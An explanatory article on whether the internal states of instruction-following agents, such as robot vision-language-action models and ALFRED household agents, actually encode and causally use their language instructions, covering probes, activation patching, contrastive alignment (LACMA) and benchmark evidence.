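# Are the internal states of instruction-following agents grounded in language, and how can that be measured?

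## What it means for an agent's internal state to follow its instruction

An instruction-following agent receives an instruction in ordinary language and acts to carry it out. Examples include a robot arm that sorts groceries on request, a simulated household robot, and a language model that operates a web browser. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina et al., 2019) calls such tasks language-conditional because the language is part of the task. In language-assisted tasks, by contrast, an agent could succeed without the text but learns faster with it. The distinction is often unclear in practice, because an agent can often infer the task from its surroundings and complete it without using the instruction. Some researchers therefore now examine the numbers that an agent's network computes between input and output, to test whether they encode the instruction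 and whether the part that encodes it affects what the agent does.

A robot arm is at a table with a ketchup bottle, a milk carton, four other groceries and a basket. It is told to "put the ketchup in the basket", and it does. This success alone doesn't show that the words had any effect. If every demonstration the robot learned from at this table was a ketchup demonstration, the sight of the table was enough. The obvious test is to give a counterfactual instruction, which is a different valid instruction in an unchanged scene, such as asking for the milk. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on four robot policies, and all four mostly kept picking up the object from the old instruction.

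Such a failure still has two possible explanations. The new instruction may not have made it through the network, or it may have made it through without affecting the action. Explaining how to tell these apart requires three terms. A policy is the trained function that maps what the agent perceives and is told to its next action, where π(a | v, ℓ) is the probability of action a given the visual observation v and the instruction ℓ. The network computes this function in layers, and the vector of numbers at any one layer is a hidden state, also called an internal state or representation. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the object the instruction names, from the hidden states of a larger network whose weights they freeze.

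Two other techniques are often used alongside probes. Contrastive learning trains a network with a loss that pulls matching pairs of representations together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so that a photograph ends up near its caption, for example. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a network into another and records how the output changes. If the "ketchup" run receives a state from the "milk" run and the arm then moves toward the milk, that state influences where the arm goes.

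### Sensitivity, decodability, alignment and causal use

Claims that an agent "understands" its instruction tend to rest on one of four properties. *Sensitivity* means that the agent's behaviour changes when the instruction changes. *Decodability* is how accurately a separately trained model can recover all or part of the instruction from a hidden state. *State-instruction alignment* is how much closer a hidden state is to the representation of its own instruction than to those of other instructions. *Causal use* means that the instruction information in a state changes the action, and showing this requires intervening on the state. In the narrow sense that matters for these agents, a state is grounded in language when it carries the current instruction and the instruction determines the agent's actions through that state. Grounding therefore requires causal use, which none of the other three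 properties guarantees.

A small hypothetical policy shows that an instruction can be decodable from the hidden state and aligned with it without affecting the action. The hidden state has three numbers. The first codes the scene and equals 1 at the ketchup table. The other two code the instruction, (1, 0) for ketchup and (0, 1) for milk. At this table, the state is therefore (1, 1, 0) when someone asks for ketchup and (1, 0, 1) when someone asks for milk. The final layer reads only the first number and sends the arm to the ketchup whenever it is 1. A probe can still recover the instruction from the last two numbers every time. The state also aligns with the instruction. The instructions' own vectors are (0, 1, 0) for ketchup and (0, 0, 1) for milk, so the ketchup state has a cosine similarity (1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles) of about 0.71 with the ketchup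 instruction and 0 with the milk instruction. Yet patching the milk state into the ketchup run still sends the arm to the ketchup, because the first number is 1 in both states.

An instruction can also be decodable from states that are poorly aligned with it. Flipping the sign of the instruction code changes the states to (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Each state then has a similarity of −0.71 with its own instruction and 0 with the other, which is the worst alignment this small network can have. A probe can still decode the instruction because it can learn the minus sign. The policy's final layer can learn it too, so the policy could still obey every command. A similarity score, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence about whether the states are grounded.

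Sensitivity to text also doesn't show that the name of an object can steer a policy. A policy that has only ever received well-formed commands might wobble the arm and drop the bottle when given a sentence about a committee meeting. The words can also steer the arm by a route that bypasses the state under study. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) separates two routes in robot policies. In one, the instruction changes how the network represents the image, and that representation guides the arm. In the other, the part that generates movements uses the instruction directly. A researcher who patches only the image representations could therefore find no effect in a policy that responds to every word, so a claim of causal use has to specify which state it is about.

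Probes can also mislead if each scene in the data comes with only one instruction, because a probe can then predict the instruction from a hidden state that encodes only the scene. The remedy is again to hold the scene fixed while changing the instruction. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) does this with world action models, which are robot policies that also learn to model how the scene will change. Its probe classifies patches of the robot's first camera image as belonging to either the instructed object or another candidate. A new instruction changes which patches count as the target but leaves the image unchanged, so the pixels alone are not enough to identify the target. The score averages the share of target patches that the probe finds and the share of other patches that it rejects, so a probe that labels every patch "target" gets 50%. In these tests, higher decodability was associated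 with better instruction following, though the paper notes that this does not establish causality.

An instruction can influence an agent's actions without the agent following it. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), who patch activations in two robot policies in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, note that their method shows whether and where language influences the action, but not whether the policy interprets it correctly. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that the robot policy π0.5, given a familiar instruction with a new verb, replayed the movement it had memorized for the original task. Given one with a new object, it replayed the movement for some other memorized task. In both cases the instruction influenced the action by selecting a stored movement, but the robot did the wrong thing. An intervention is therefore most informative when researchers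 predict the direction of the change. The arm should go to the object named in the patched-in instruction, and merely deviating from the old path should not count.

### When ignoring the instruction costs nothing

Most of these robots learn by imitation. Training adjusts the policy so that it gives a high probability to the action that a human demonstrator took, and the instruction affects the result only so far as it improves that prediction. The possible improvement has an exact measure, the conditional mutual information between action and instruction given the scene:

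I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The formula takes the uncertainty about the action given the scene alone and subtracts the uncertainty given both the scene and the instruction.

Suppose the training data contain two tables, and every demonstration moves the ketchup at the first and the milk at the second. The table determines the action, so H(a | v) is 0, and the mutual information between instruction and action given v is also 0 bits. A policy that ignores language can give probability 1 to every demonstrated action. It then has 100% accuracy and a training loss as low as that of a policy that uses the full instruction.

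If both tasks occur equally often at each table, and the arm goes left for one and right for the other, the scene alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the direction. The instruction removes it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A policy that ignores the instruction does best by giving each direction a probability of one half. It is then right half the time and has one extra bit of loss per decision, so training to reduce the loss favors a policy that uses the instruction.

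Real data fall between these extremes, usually near the one where the instruction adds no information about the action. If 95% of the demonstrations at a table move the ketchup and 5% move the milk, the instruction provides only 0.29 bits, and a policy that ignores it is right 95% of the time. More varied wording does not help by itself, because the instructions have to call for different actions. If half the ketchup demonstrations are labeled "grab the red bottle", the instruction is harder to guess from the scene, but the action is not, so the mutual information between instruction and action does not increase.

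In *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turn this into a general bound. Mutual information is symmetric, so I(a; ℓ | v) can never exceed H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given only the scene. If that uncertainty is at most ε, the best vision-only policy has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy with language. To estimate ε, they trained a classifier to guess the instruction from one randomly chosen video frame. The remaining entropy was 1.6 × 10⁻⁹, effectively zero, on a standard set of ten simulated object-moving tasks, and 7.2 × 10⁻² on a more varied set of their own with 75 instructions.

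Even the larger figure is small. One likely reason is that a demonstration has many frames but only one instruction, and once the gripper is halfway to the milk, the task is clear from the frame alone. In the example with two equally likely tasks, if only the first tenth of the frames are ambiguous, the instruction adds an average of 0.1 bits of information per frame instead of 1 bit.

The bound shows that a policy can ignore the instruction and still fit the training data well, but this does not mean that training will produce such a policy, since one that reads the instruction fits the data just as well. Xu and colleagues argue that training favors the policy that ignores the instruction because a policy with one fewer input is easier to learn. *APT* (2026), which derives the same bound, adds that the part of the network that produces movements starts from random weights, and that gradient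 descent then tends toward the vision-only solution, which it calls the visual shortcut. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) describes the outcome in Bayesian terms, as a prior over actions, set by the scene alone, that is too strong for the instruction to overturn.

These arguments are plausible but not conclusive, and the behavioural evidence is stronger. Xu and colleagues tested π0.5 on the ten object-moving tasks and found that it succeeded 98% of the time with the original instructions and 96% with reworded ones. When the instruction asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell to 1%. Two other well-known policies, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero on the changed task. A policy that ignored the instruction would also succeed with reworded instructions, so the 96% alone doesn't show that π0.5 understands paraphrases.

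### The parts of a vision-language-action model

π0.5 belongs to the class of vision-language-action models, or VLAs: robot policies that start from a pretrained model of images and text and learn to output robot actions. Many VLAs have two parts. The vision-language model turns the camera images and the instruction into a sequence of vectors, one per image patch or piece of text, which the field calls tokens. The action expert turns these into movements. The name comes from *π0* (2024), the predecessor of π0.5, which set 300 million new parameters for actions beside a vision-language model with 3 billion.

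The action expert usually learns by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated action sequence x₁ with random noise x₀ in some proportion t, giving x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁. The network learns to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ from this mixture and the scene and instruction tokens. At run time, the expert starts from pure noise and takes a few steps along the directions it predicts to produce an executable action sequence.

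π0.5 takes ten steps, according to *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the paper in which the company Physical Intelligence presented the model. The version studied in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) has an action expert of 18 layers that produces 50 actions at a time, each with seven numbers for the shift, rotation and gripper. The instruction can affect these numbers only by changing the predicted directions. If the model starts from the same noise and predicts the same directions for "ketchup" and "milk", the arm follows the same path.

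VLAs differ in how the instruction reaches the action expert. In π0.5, the two parts run side by side through a shared stack of layers. At each layer, the action tokens draw information from the image and text tokens through self-attention, the operation that passes information between tokens in a transformer, and a mask stops information from flowing the other way. The image and text tokens also exchange information with each other, so an image token may already carry part of the instruction when the action expert draws on it. This is how the two routes in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* arise.

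The household robots that Black and colleagues built add a step. The model first turns a broad command, such as "put away the dishes", into a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and the action expert works from the subtask alone. A probe of the action expert should therefore test for the subtask, because the expert's internal state need not encode the original command.

GR00T N1.7, from the chip maker NVIDIA, keeps the two parts further apart. NVIDIA (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model in which a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason2-2B feeds a separate 32-layer action network. The design goes back to *GR00T N1* (2025), where the action network reads the vision-language model's output through cross-attention layers. Wulff and Cangelosi report that in N1.7 these layers alternate with self-attention layers among the action tokens, and that a mask lets the action network read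 text tokens only at every fourth layer by default. In π0.5, text can enter at any layer. Neither model has a separate component for matching words to objects, so if the vision-language model does not connect "milk" to the carton on the left, the action network has no other source for that connection.

### The LIBERO benchmark

Much of the evidence on VLAs comes from *LIBERO*, a simulated test bed of 130 manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it originally to study robots that learn one task after another. Each of three ten-task suites isolates one kind of variation. In the Spatial suite the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but the scene has two identical bowls and the instruction identifies the right one by its position. In the Object suite every task moves a different object. In the Goal suite all ten tasks share the same objects in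 the same layout and differ only in what the robot should do with them. The other 100 tasks mix these kinds of variation, and researchers commonly use ten long ones as a fourth suite, Long.

A policy needs the instruction to identify the task in the Goal suite, but not in the Object suite. An Object scene contains several things the robot could pick up, but each scene is paired with only one task in training, so the set of objects on the table identifies the task. All ten Goal tasks start from scenes that look the same. The first frame therefore leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, of uncertainty about the instruction, and a policy without the instruction should pick the right task about one time in ten. Results from *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) match this prediction closely. A policy trained on images alone succeeded in 99.6% of Object trials and 9.8% of Goal trials.

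Jiang and colleagues studied the same difference in policies trained normally, with instructions, by corrupting the text at test time. In one condition they replaced the object words with random nouns, and in the other they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The table gives π0.5's success rates on the original tasks, in percent.

| LIBERO suite | What differs between tasks | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
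|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Position of the bowl to move | 98.8 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Object | Object to move | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects | 98.0 | 81.5 | 11.7 |
| Long | Several kinds of variation, in long tasks | 92.4 | 94.2 | 78.6 |

The Object row shows that a policy can be sensitive to its instruction without using the content. An unrelated sentence reduces π0.5's successes by a third, so the text does affect the action. Yet when the instruction names random things instead of the object to move, the robot still moves the usual object 96.6% of the time. Success therefore depends on the text looking like a command, but hardly on the noun. On Goal, the unrelated sentence lowers π0.5's success rate to 11.7%, close to the 10% expected from a blind guess, and GR00T N1.7's to 4.0%. Random nouns lower success less than the unrelated sentence does there,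 presumably because the verb and sentence structure still distinguish many of the ten tasks.

A high score on the Object suite is therefore poor evidence that a policy follows language. A high score on the Goal suite is better evidence, but a policy only has to tell ten instructions apart to earn it. In line with this, Liu and colleagues found that the earlier, smaller policies they trained did no better with a pretrained language model's embeddings of the task descriptions than with embeddings of bare task numbers.

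### Grounding and the symbol grounding problem

The word "grounding" has an older and broader meaning in philosophy and cognitive science. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads", and compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, extend the question to language models, which compute with vectors instead of symbols. They distinguish five senses of grounding and consider the referential one, the link between a representation and the thing in the world it stands for, central to the problem. They argue that some language models can have that link, particularly after fine-tuning on human feedback, and that neither images nor a body is necessary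 or sufficient for it. But Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, holds that ChatGPT lacks the direct sensorimotor grounding that would connect its words to their referents, and *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models circumvent the problem without solving it. The narrower question of whether an agent's internal state follows its instruction can be studied without settling this dispute. A policy that maps ten code numbers to ten movements can pass every test of causal use without showing that the numbers have any intrinsic meaning to it. A robot could also contain a language model whose words are connected to the world in whatever way philosophers require, and still move its arm according to how the table looks instead of what the instruction says.

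## A household agent trained to match its states to its instructions (LACMA, 2023)

If a policy tends to infer its task from the scene, an obvious remedy is to train its hidden states to match the instruction. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried this with a simulated household agent in *LACMA* (Language-Aligning Contrastive Learning with Meta-Actions). The agent's success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 3.5% to 8.2%, and its states became easier to match with the right instruction. It is less clear that the better match caused the higher success rate.

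### ALFRED and Episodic Transformer

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark for this work, which is set in 120 simulated kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. It has seven types of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere. Planning software with complete knowledge of each room generated 8,055 demonstrations, which average 50 actions. Crowd workers watched each one on video and wrote a goal, such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker", and an instruction for every step, such as "Walk to the coffee maker on the right". At least three workers described each demonstration, giving 25,743 sets of directions.

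The agent sees only through its own camera. It chooses among 13 actions: five move the agent or its camera, seven handle objects, and one ends the episode. An episode counts as a success only if every condition of the task holds at the end. For "Put a hot potato slice on the counter", an agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of four conditions and fails. People completed 91% of 100 tasks in rooms outside the training set. Shridhar and colleagues' best agent, a recurrent network, completed 0.5%.

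ALFRED scores agents separately in familiar rooms, which appear in the training data, and in unfamiliar ones. The validation set has 820 episodes in familiar rooms and 821 in unfamiliar ones, and the test set has 1,533 and 1,529, respectively.

LACMA builds on Episodic Transformer, an agent that Pashevich, Schmid and Sun (2021) introduced in *Episodic Transformer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*. A transformer takes in the words of the goal and step-by-step instructions, every camera frame so far and earlier actions. It outputs one vector per frame, and a single additional layer turns the latest vector into the next action. That vector is the hidden state that LACMA aligns with the instructions.

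Yang and colleagues retrained Episodic Transformer on ALFRED's standard training data. The agent completed 34.7% of validation tasks in familiar rooms and 3.5% in unfamiliar ones. When they removed the step-by-step instructions at test time and left only the goal, it still completed 22.0% of tasks in familiar rooms, but only 0.8% in unfamiliar ones.

They concluded that such agents memorize what they see in training instead of learning to follow instructions. The result supports a narrower claim, that the agent could often do without the step-by-step directions, because it still had the goal. ALFRED has 2,685 combinations of task, object, destination and room, or about 22 per room, so an agent can rarely infer the task from the room alone. An agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained without any text completed none of the validation tasks. Episodic Transformer was therefore almost certainly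 using the goal. Once an agent has the goal and has learned where the fridge is in a particular kitchen, "turn left and walk to the fridge" adds little information about the next action. The directions mattered more in unfamiliar rooms, where removing them cut success by about three quarters, compared with just over a third in familiar rooms.

The scene can also give away the next step within a task. Shridhar and colleagues moved an agent along a demonstration to the start of a step and let it carry out that step alone. In familiar rooms, an agent without text scored 87% on heating an object, and the same kind of agent with text scored 85%. An agent that stands at a microwave with a potato in hand has little else to do. Text made more difference to finding the way, where the scores were 49% with it and 28% without. (These scores also penalize detours.)

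### An earlier attempt to measure alignment

Two years before LACMA, Chiang, Yeh and colleagues asked in *Are you doing what I say?* (2021) whether ALFRED agents attend to the right instruction at the right time. ALFRED's data match each action in a demonstration to a step instruction. Their boundary adherence score is the share of time steps at which the word with the most attention belongs to the current instruction. A second version uses the gradient instead of attention, measuring how strongly a small change in a word's vector would affect the loss on the next action.

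Agents with higher scores did not always complete more tasks. In familiar rooms, Shridhar and colleagues' recurrent agent scored 0.59 and completed 3.7% of tasks, while MOCA, a newer agent, scored 0.45 and completed 19.2%. Attention spread at random would score 0.29.

Chiang and colleagues also tried to improve the alignment. They gave MOCA a "program counter", a running number that tracks the current instruction and weakens attention to the others, and added a loss that trains the counter to be accurate. In unfamiliar rooms, the adherence score rose from 0.44 to 0.72, but success barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.9%. When they supplied the correct count themselves, adherence reached 0.99 and success fell to 0.5%.

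Near-perfect attention to the current instruction was therefore not enough, and may have done harm. Chiang and colleagues suspect that the agent needs information from neighbouring instructions, for example to tell when a step is complete. The correct count also exists only for the demonstrated path, so it may mislead an agent that has left that path.

### The contrastive loss

LACMA aligns the hidden states instead of the attention weights. With sₜ for the state at time t and wₙ for the vector of instruction n, its contrastive loss is:

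L = − Σₜ log [ exp(sₜ · w_pos(t) / τ) / Σₙ exp(sₜ · wₙ / τ) ]

The state sₜ is the vector from which the agent predicts its action. The vector wₙ is the transformer's output at a marker that follows step instruction n. Text attends only to other text in this network, so wₙ does not depend on the scene. The index of the instruction that the demonstration is carrying out at time t is pos(t). The dot denotes the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A smaller temperature τ amplifies differences between inner products.

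The sum over n in the denominator covers the state's own instruction and a set of wrong ones, called negatives. Some negatives are other steps of the same task, and the rest come from other tasks. The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability given to the state's own instruction among all of these, so the loss is small when the state matches that instruction much better than it matches the negatives.

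In a made-up example, the agent is carrying a dirty mug to the sink, and its state is (2, 1, 0). The current instruction, "carry the mug to the sink", has the vector (1, 0, 0). A later step of the same task, "put the mug in the coffee maker", has (0, 1, 0). "Pick up the pillow", from a bedroom task, has (0, 0, 1). The state's inner products with these vectors are 2, 1 and 0. With τ = 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The right instruction gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.665, and the loss is −log 0.665 = 0.41. A state with no information about the instruction would give each instruction a probability of one third, and the loss would be log 3 = 1.10.

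During training, the gradient would move this state toward the sink instruction with a weight of 0.335, which is the probability still missing from the right answer. It would move the state away from the coffee-maker instruction with a weight of 0.245 and from the pillow instruction with a weight of 0.090. The most confusable negative therefore has the largest effect of the negatives. If training also changes the instruction vectors, they move apart in the same way.

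A standard result links losses of this kind to mutual information. Suppose that each state faces N candidates, of which one is its own instruction and the others are independent random draws from all instructions. If L̄ is the average loss per state, then:

I(s; w) ≥ log N − L̄

Guessing among N equally likely candidates gives an average loss of log N. A state can reduce this loss only by carrying information about its instruction, so the average reduction is a lower bound on the amount of information it carries. With three candidates and an average loss of 0.41, the bound is 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69 nats, or about 1 bit. The bound can never exceed log N, so showing that a state carries a lot of information requires many candidates. Yang and colleagues do not use this bound, and their loss does not quite meet its conditions, because steps of the same task are not independent draws.

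Even where the bound holds, it leaves open where the state's information comes from. If v is what the agent has seen, then:

I(s; w) ≤ I(v; w) + I(s; w | v)

I(v; w) measures how much information the scene carries about the instruction, and I(s; w | v) measures how much the state adds once the scene is known. A state that only records the scene can carry as much information about the instruction as I(v; w), even though its I(s; w | v) is zero.

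LACMA's negatives allow this. Many negatives from other tasks presumably belong to other rooms, so a state that encodes "bedroom" can rule out "open the microwave". Steps of the same task are harder to tell apart because the room is the same, but the camera often shows the agent's progress, for instance when it is holding a clean mug. Neither kind of negative is a counterfactual instruction for the current camera view.

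The loss also does not force the agent to act on the information. The layer that predicts the action takes as input the same vector that the loss aligns, which makes that vector a better place to intervene than the attention weights. But the layer can still rely on other directions in the vector, as in the hypothetical policy whose final layer read only the scene.

### Meta-actions and the two training stages

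Yang and colleagues saw a second obstacle in the mismatch between sentences and single movements. "Take a half step left" corresponds to four actions in ALFRED (rotate left, move ahead, rotate right, move ahead), none of which means "step left" by itself. They therefore defined ten meta-actions, recurring patterns such as "step left", "turn around" and "move forward", and trained the agent to predict these as well.

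To label the demonstrations, LACMA writes each action as a letter: *l* and *r* for rotations, *m* for a move ahead, *u* and *d* for tilting the camera, and *i* for any handling of an object. Each meta-action is a pattern of letters. "Step left", for example, is an *l*, then up to three *m*'s, then an *r*. Because every kind of handling becomes the same letter, the meta-actions describe how the agent moves but not whether it picks up a tomato or slices it.

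Many action sequences can be divided into meta-actions in more than one way. The sequence *l m m r m* could be "turn left, move forward, turn right, move forward" or "step left, move forward". Yang and colleagues choose the shortest series, following the minimum description length principle. Dynamic programming finds it without trying every combination. For each position in the sequence, the algorithm stores the smallest number of meta-actions that covers the actions so far. This number is 1 after *l*, and 2 after *l m* and *l m m*. After *l m m r* it drops back to 1, because "step left" covers all four actions. The final *m* raises it to 2. On average, this method shortens a demonstration from about 50 actions to about 10 meta-actions.

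The agent is trained in two stages, each with 20 passes through the data. In the first, it learns to predict the meta-action labels. In the second, it learns to predict the original actions, basing each prediction on a meta-action it has predicted itself. Both stages also use the contrastive loss. Because a choice among ten meta-actions has no gradient, the second stage uses Gumbel-softmax to let the training signal pass through it.

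The agent needed to train on its own predictions in the second stage. When that stage used the correct labels instead, success was only 1.6% in unfamiliar rooms and fell to 24.7% in familiar ones, because the agent had learned to depend on labels that it does not have at test time.

### Which gains are clear

In unfamiliar rooms, LACMA raised success from 3.5% to 8.2% on the validation set and from 4.7% to 9.2% on the test set. Success rose less in familiar rooms, from 34.7% to 36.9% on the validation set. Yang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two additions. The table gives success rates in percent and converts the last into approximate numbers of episodes.

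| Contrastive loss | Meta-actions | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms | Successes in 821 unfamiliar episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 34.7 | 3.5 | 29 |
| Yes | No | 35.4 | 5.0 | 41 |
| No | Yes | 31.5 | 2.7 | 22 |
| Yes | Yes | 36.9 | 8.2 | 67 |

Rough standard errors indicate which of these differences could be chance. The standard error of a success rate p over n episodes is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.64 percentage points for 3.5% and 0.76 for 5.0%. The standard error of the difference between them is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.0 point. The 1.5-point gain from the contrastive loss alone is therefore not a clear improvement, and the 0.8-point drop from meta-actions alone is not clear either. The full method's 4.7-point gain is about four standard errors, and its 3.2-point lead over the contrastive loss alone is about 2.6 standard errors.

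These standard errors are probably too small, because the 821 episodes are not independent. They take place in only four rooms, and several share a demonstration and differ only in who wrote the directions. If the episodes succeeded or failed in groups of three, the errors would grow by a factor of √3. The full method would still be 2.4 standard errors ahead of the baseline, but only 1.5 ahead of the contrastive loss alone. However, comparing agents on the same episodes can make the errors smaller. Differences between training runs add uncertainty, and Yang and colleagues report a single figure for each version.

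So the combination helps, but the experiment does not show that aligning the states helps by itself. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with meta-actions alone predicts them from visual cues and then carries its mistakes into its actions, and that the contrastive loss prevents this. The table fits that explanation, but they did not measure how aligned the states were in the two partial versions. They could have found, for example, that the contrastive loss alone aligns the states as well as the combination does but leads to fewer successes.

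Other changes to training gave similar gains. Pashevich and colleagues had already raised Episodic Transformer to 7.3% in the unfamiliar validation rooms and 8.6% in the unfamiliar test rooms, which is statistically indistinguishable from LACMA. They first trained its language encoder to translate human directions into a simple command language, with phrases like "Put Apple Table", and then added 44,996 demonstrations labeled in that language. This version scored 46.6% in familiar validation rooms, much better than LACMA.

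Yang and colleagues left the older agent out of their comparison because, they said, its extra demonstrations came from the unfamiliar rooms. Pashevich and colleagues state that they generated those demonstrations in the training rooms. If that is right, comparing the two agents is fair in this respect, though the older one still learned from about three times as many demonstrations.

### The retrieval probe and two other tests

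To test whether the states matched the instructions better, Yang and colleagues trained a single-layer probe to pick the current step instruction from a list, given a state. The table shows the percentage of states for which its first choice was right.

| Instructions in the list | Episodic Transformer, familiar rooms | LACMA, familiar rooms | Episodic Transformer, unfamiliar rooms | LACMA, unfamiliar rooms |
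|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91.5 | 96.8 | 87.9 | 91.2 |
| 1,000 | 62.3 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| 5,000 | 33.0 | 53.9 | 28.2 | 46.4 |

LACMA's states do better in every comparison, and a random guess among 5,000 candidates would be right 0.02% of the time. But the probe closely resembles the contrastive loss, since both involve finding the instruction that best matches a state, so an agent trained with that loss should do well on the probe. The probe also shows something new, which is that the match carries over to rooms outside the training data.

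The longest list, 5,000 instructions in unfamiliar rooms, may also test more than an agent needs. LACMA ranked the right instruction in its top five 94.3% of the time, and first about half as often. Since several people described each demonstration, many of the closest alternatives are probably near-paraphrases, such as "go to the sink" and "walk over to the sink". To tell these apart, the state must preserve the exact wording, which doesn't affect what the agent should do.

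In unfamiliar rooms, the probe picked the right instruction out of 100 from the states of the baseline, Episodic Transformer, 87.9% of the time, yet the agent completed only 3.5% of its tasks. A lack of decodable information about the current step is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it fails. However, the correct step is known only along the demonstrated path, so the probed states presumably come from there and may carry more of this information than the states an agent reaches after a wrong turn.

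A simpler explanation for the low success rate is that the tasks are long. Pashevich and colleagues found that their agent completed 59.6% of individual steps in unfamiliar rooms when it started each one from the right place. If each step succeeded independently, the agent would complete 0.596^6.5, or 3.5%, of its tasks, which average 6.5 steps. By the same arithmetic, raising the success rate per step from about 60% to 68% would be enough to produce LACMA's 8.2%. The assumption of independence is crude. In familiar rooms, it predicts that the agent would complete 19% of tasks, but the agent completed 33.8%. Still, the calculation shows how a modest improvement in carrying out steps, whatever its source, can more than double the success rate.

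Yang and colleagues also changed the instructions and measured how effectively each agent altered its output. Episodic Transformer scored 48.2 in familiar rooms and 47.7 in unfamiliar ones, while LACMA scored 79.7 and 79.1. They do not explain how they changed the instructions or computed the scores, so the results are evidence that the agents respond to changes in instructions, but not that they do what the new instructions ask. The scores also suggest that insensitivity to language does not explain the failures in unfamiliar rooms. Each agent is nearly as sensitive there as in familiar rooms, yet Episodic Transformer's success rate is ten times lower and LACMA's more than four times lower. Shridhar and colleagues attributed the same drop in their own agents to unfamiliar layouts and objects, which could cause an agent to fail even if it reads every instruction correctly.

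A third set of scores compares the agent's route with the demonstrated one. Path coverage measures how closely the agent passes by the points of the demonstrated route. The length score falls when the agent's route is too long or too short, and a combined score weights coverage by length. In unfamiliar rooms, LACMA raised coverage from 82.4 to 85.4, the length score from 50.1 to 52.3 and the combined score from 41.3 to 45.3. These gains are small compared with the gain in success rate, which more than doubled. Episodic Transformer's high coverage also shows that it went to roughly the right places in many episodes that it failed. Staying close to the route is only weak evidence of following the instructions, because an agent that guesses the task from the goal and the room would often take the same route.

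### What the fall to zero shows

Without step-by-step instructions, LACMA's success rate dropped to 0.0% in both kinds of rooms. Yang and colleagues consider this a good result because they took Episodic Transformer's 22.0% success rate as a sign that it was ignoring language. The drop does show that LACMA depends on the step instructions.

But the input still included the goal, and an agent that understood "put a washed mug in the coffee maker" should sometimes manage it in a kitchen it has trained in. Training may instead have tied the agent to a particular input format. Both training stages push every state toward the vector of some step instruction. Removing the steps removes those vectors and gives the network a kind of input that was absent from training. An agent that had only learned to need a list of steps in its input would fail in the same way as one that had learned to follow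 the steps.

A counterfactual instruction in the same format, such as "walk to the sink" in place of "walk to the fridge", would separate the two explanations. Activation patching between the two runs would test whether the state affects what the agent does. Yang and colleagues report neither test. Their results show better decodability, greater sensitivity and more successes, but they do not show that the agent causally uses the aligned part of its state.

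### ALFRED since 2023

LACMA's success rates are now mainly of historical interest. *EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reached 62.4% in the unfamiliar test rooms, which put it first on the public leaderboard in August 2024. In *RePlan-Bot*, Gong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report 47.6% with step-by-step instructions and 44.8% with the goal alone. They call this the state of the art, but their comparison leaves out EPO. *AtomTree* (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) reached 41.2% from the goal alone, using the general-purpose language model DeepSeek-V3 as the planner without training it on any ALFRED demonstrations. All of these scores are well below the human score of 91%. Researchers still test new models on ALFRED, including nine in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026).

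The gap between familiar and unfamiliar rooms has also narrowed or disappeared. AtomTree scored 39.9% in familiar test rooms, slightly less than in unfamiliar ones, and EPO scored 64.8%, slightly more. Neither method uses a contrastive loss to train hidden states to match instructions. In both, a language model turns the instruction into short subgoals or commands, and a separate component carries them out without access to the original instruction.

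This lets a reader check part of the alignment in plain text, without a probe. In one ALFRED task, a worker had written "pick up the dog from the desk" about a statue of a dog, and Zhao and colleagues' planner produced the subgoals "Moveto desk" and "Pickup statue". Errors in the plan are still common. Zhai and colleagues studied FLARE, an earlier agent with a language model as its planner, and found that wrong plans accounted for 68.7% of its failures on tasks that needed more than seven planned steps.

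## Robots that learn one representation for instructions and goals (GRIF and TRA)

LACMA's contrastive loss needs a written instruction for every step of every demonstration. For physical robots, both demonstrations and descriptions are hard to collect. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) names data and generalization as the field's two central bottlenecks. Even when a recording has no description, its last camera frame shows what the robot achieved. A robot can therefore learn from such recordings to reach a goal given as an image. If instructions and goal images share one vector space, the robot can also use what it learned from images to follow instructions given in words.

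GRIF (2023) and TRA (2025), which share several authors, both build on this idea. GRIF followed new instructions in 79% of trials, compared with 40% for the best of four baselines. Its tests are good evidence that the shared vectors steer the robot. TRA also aligns present states with future ones, which raised success on 13 tasks from 20% to 78%. This gain seems to have little to do with language, since it is almost as large when the robot gets a goal image instead of words.

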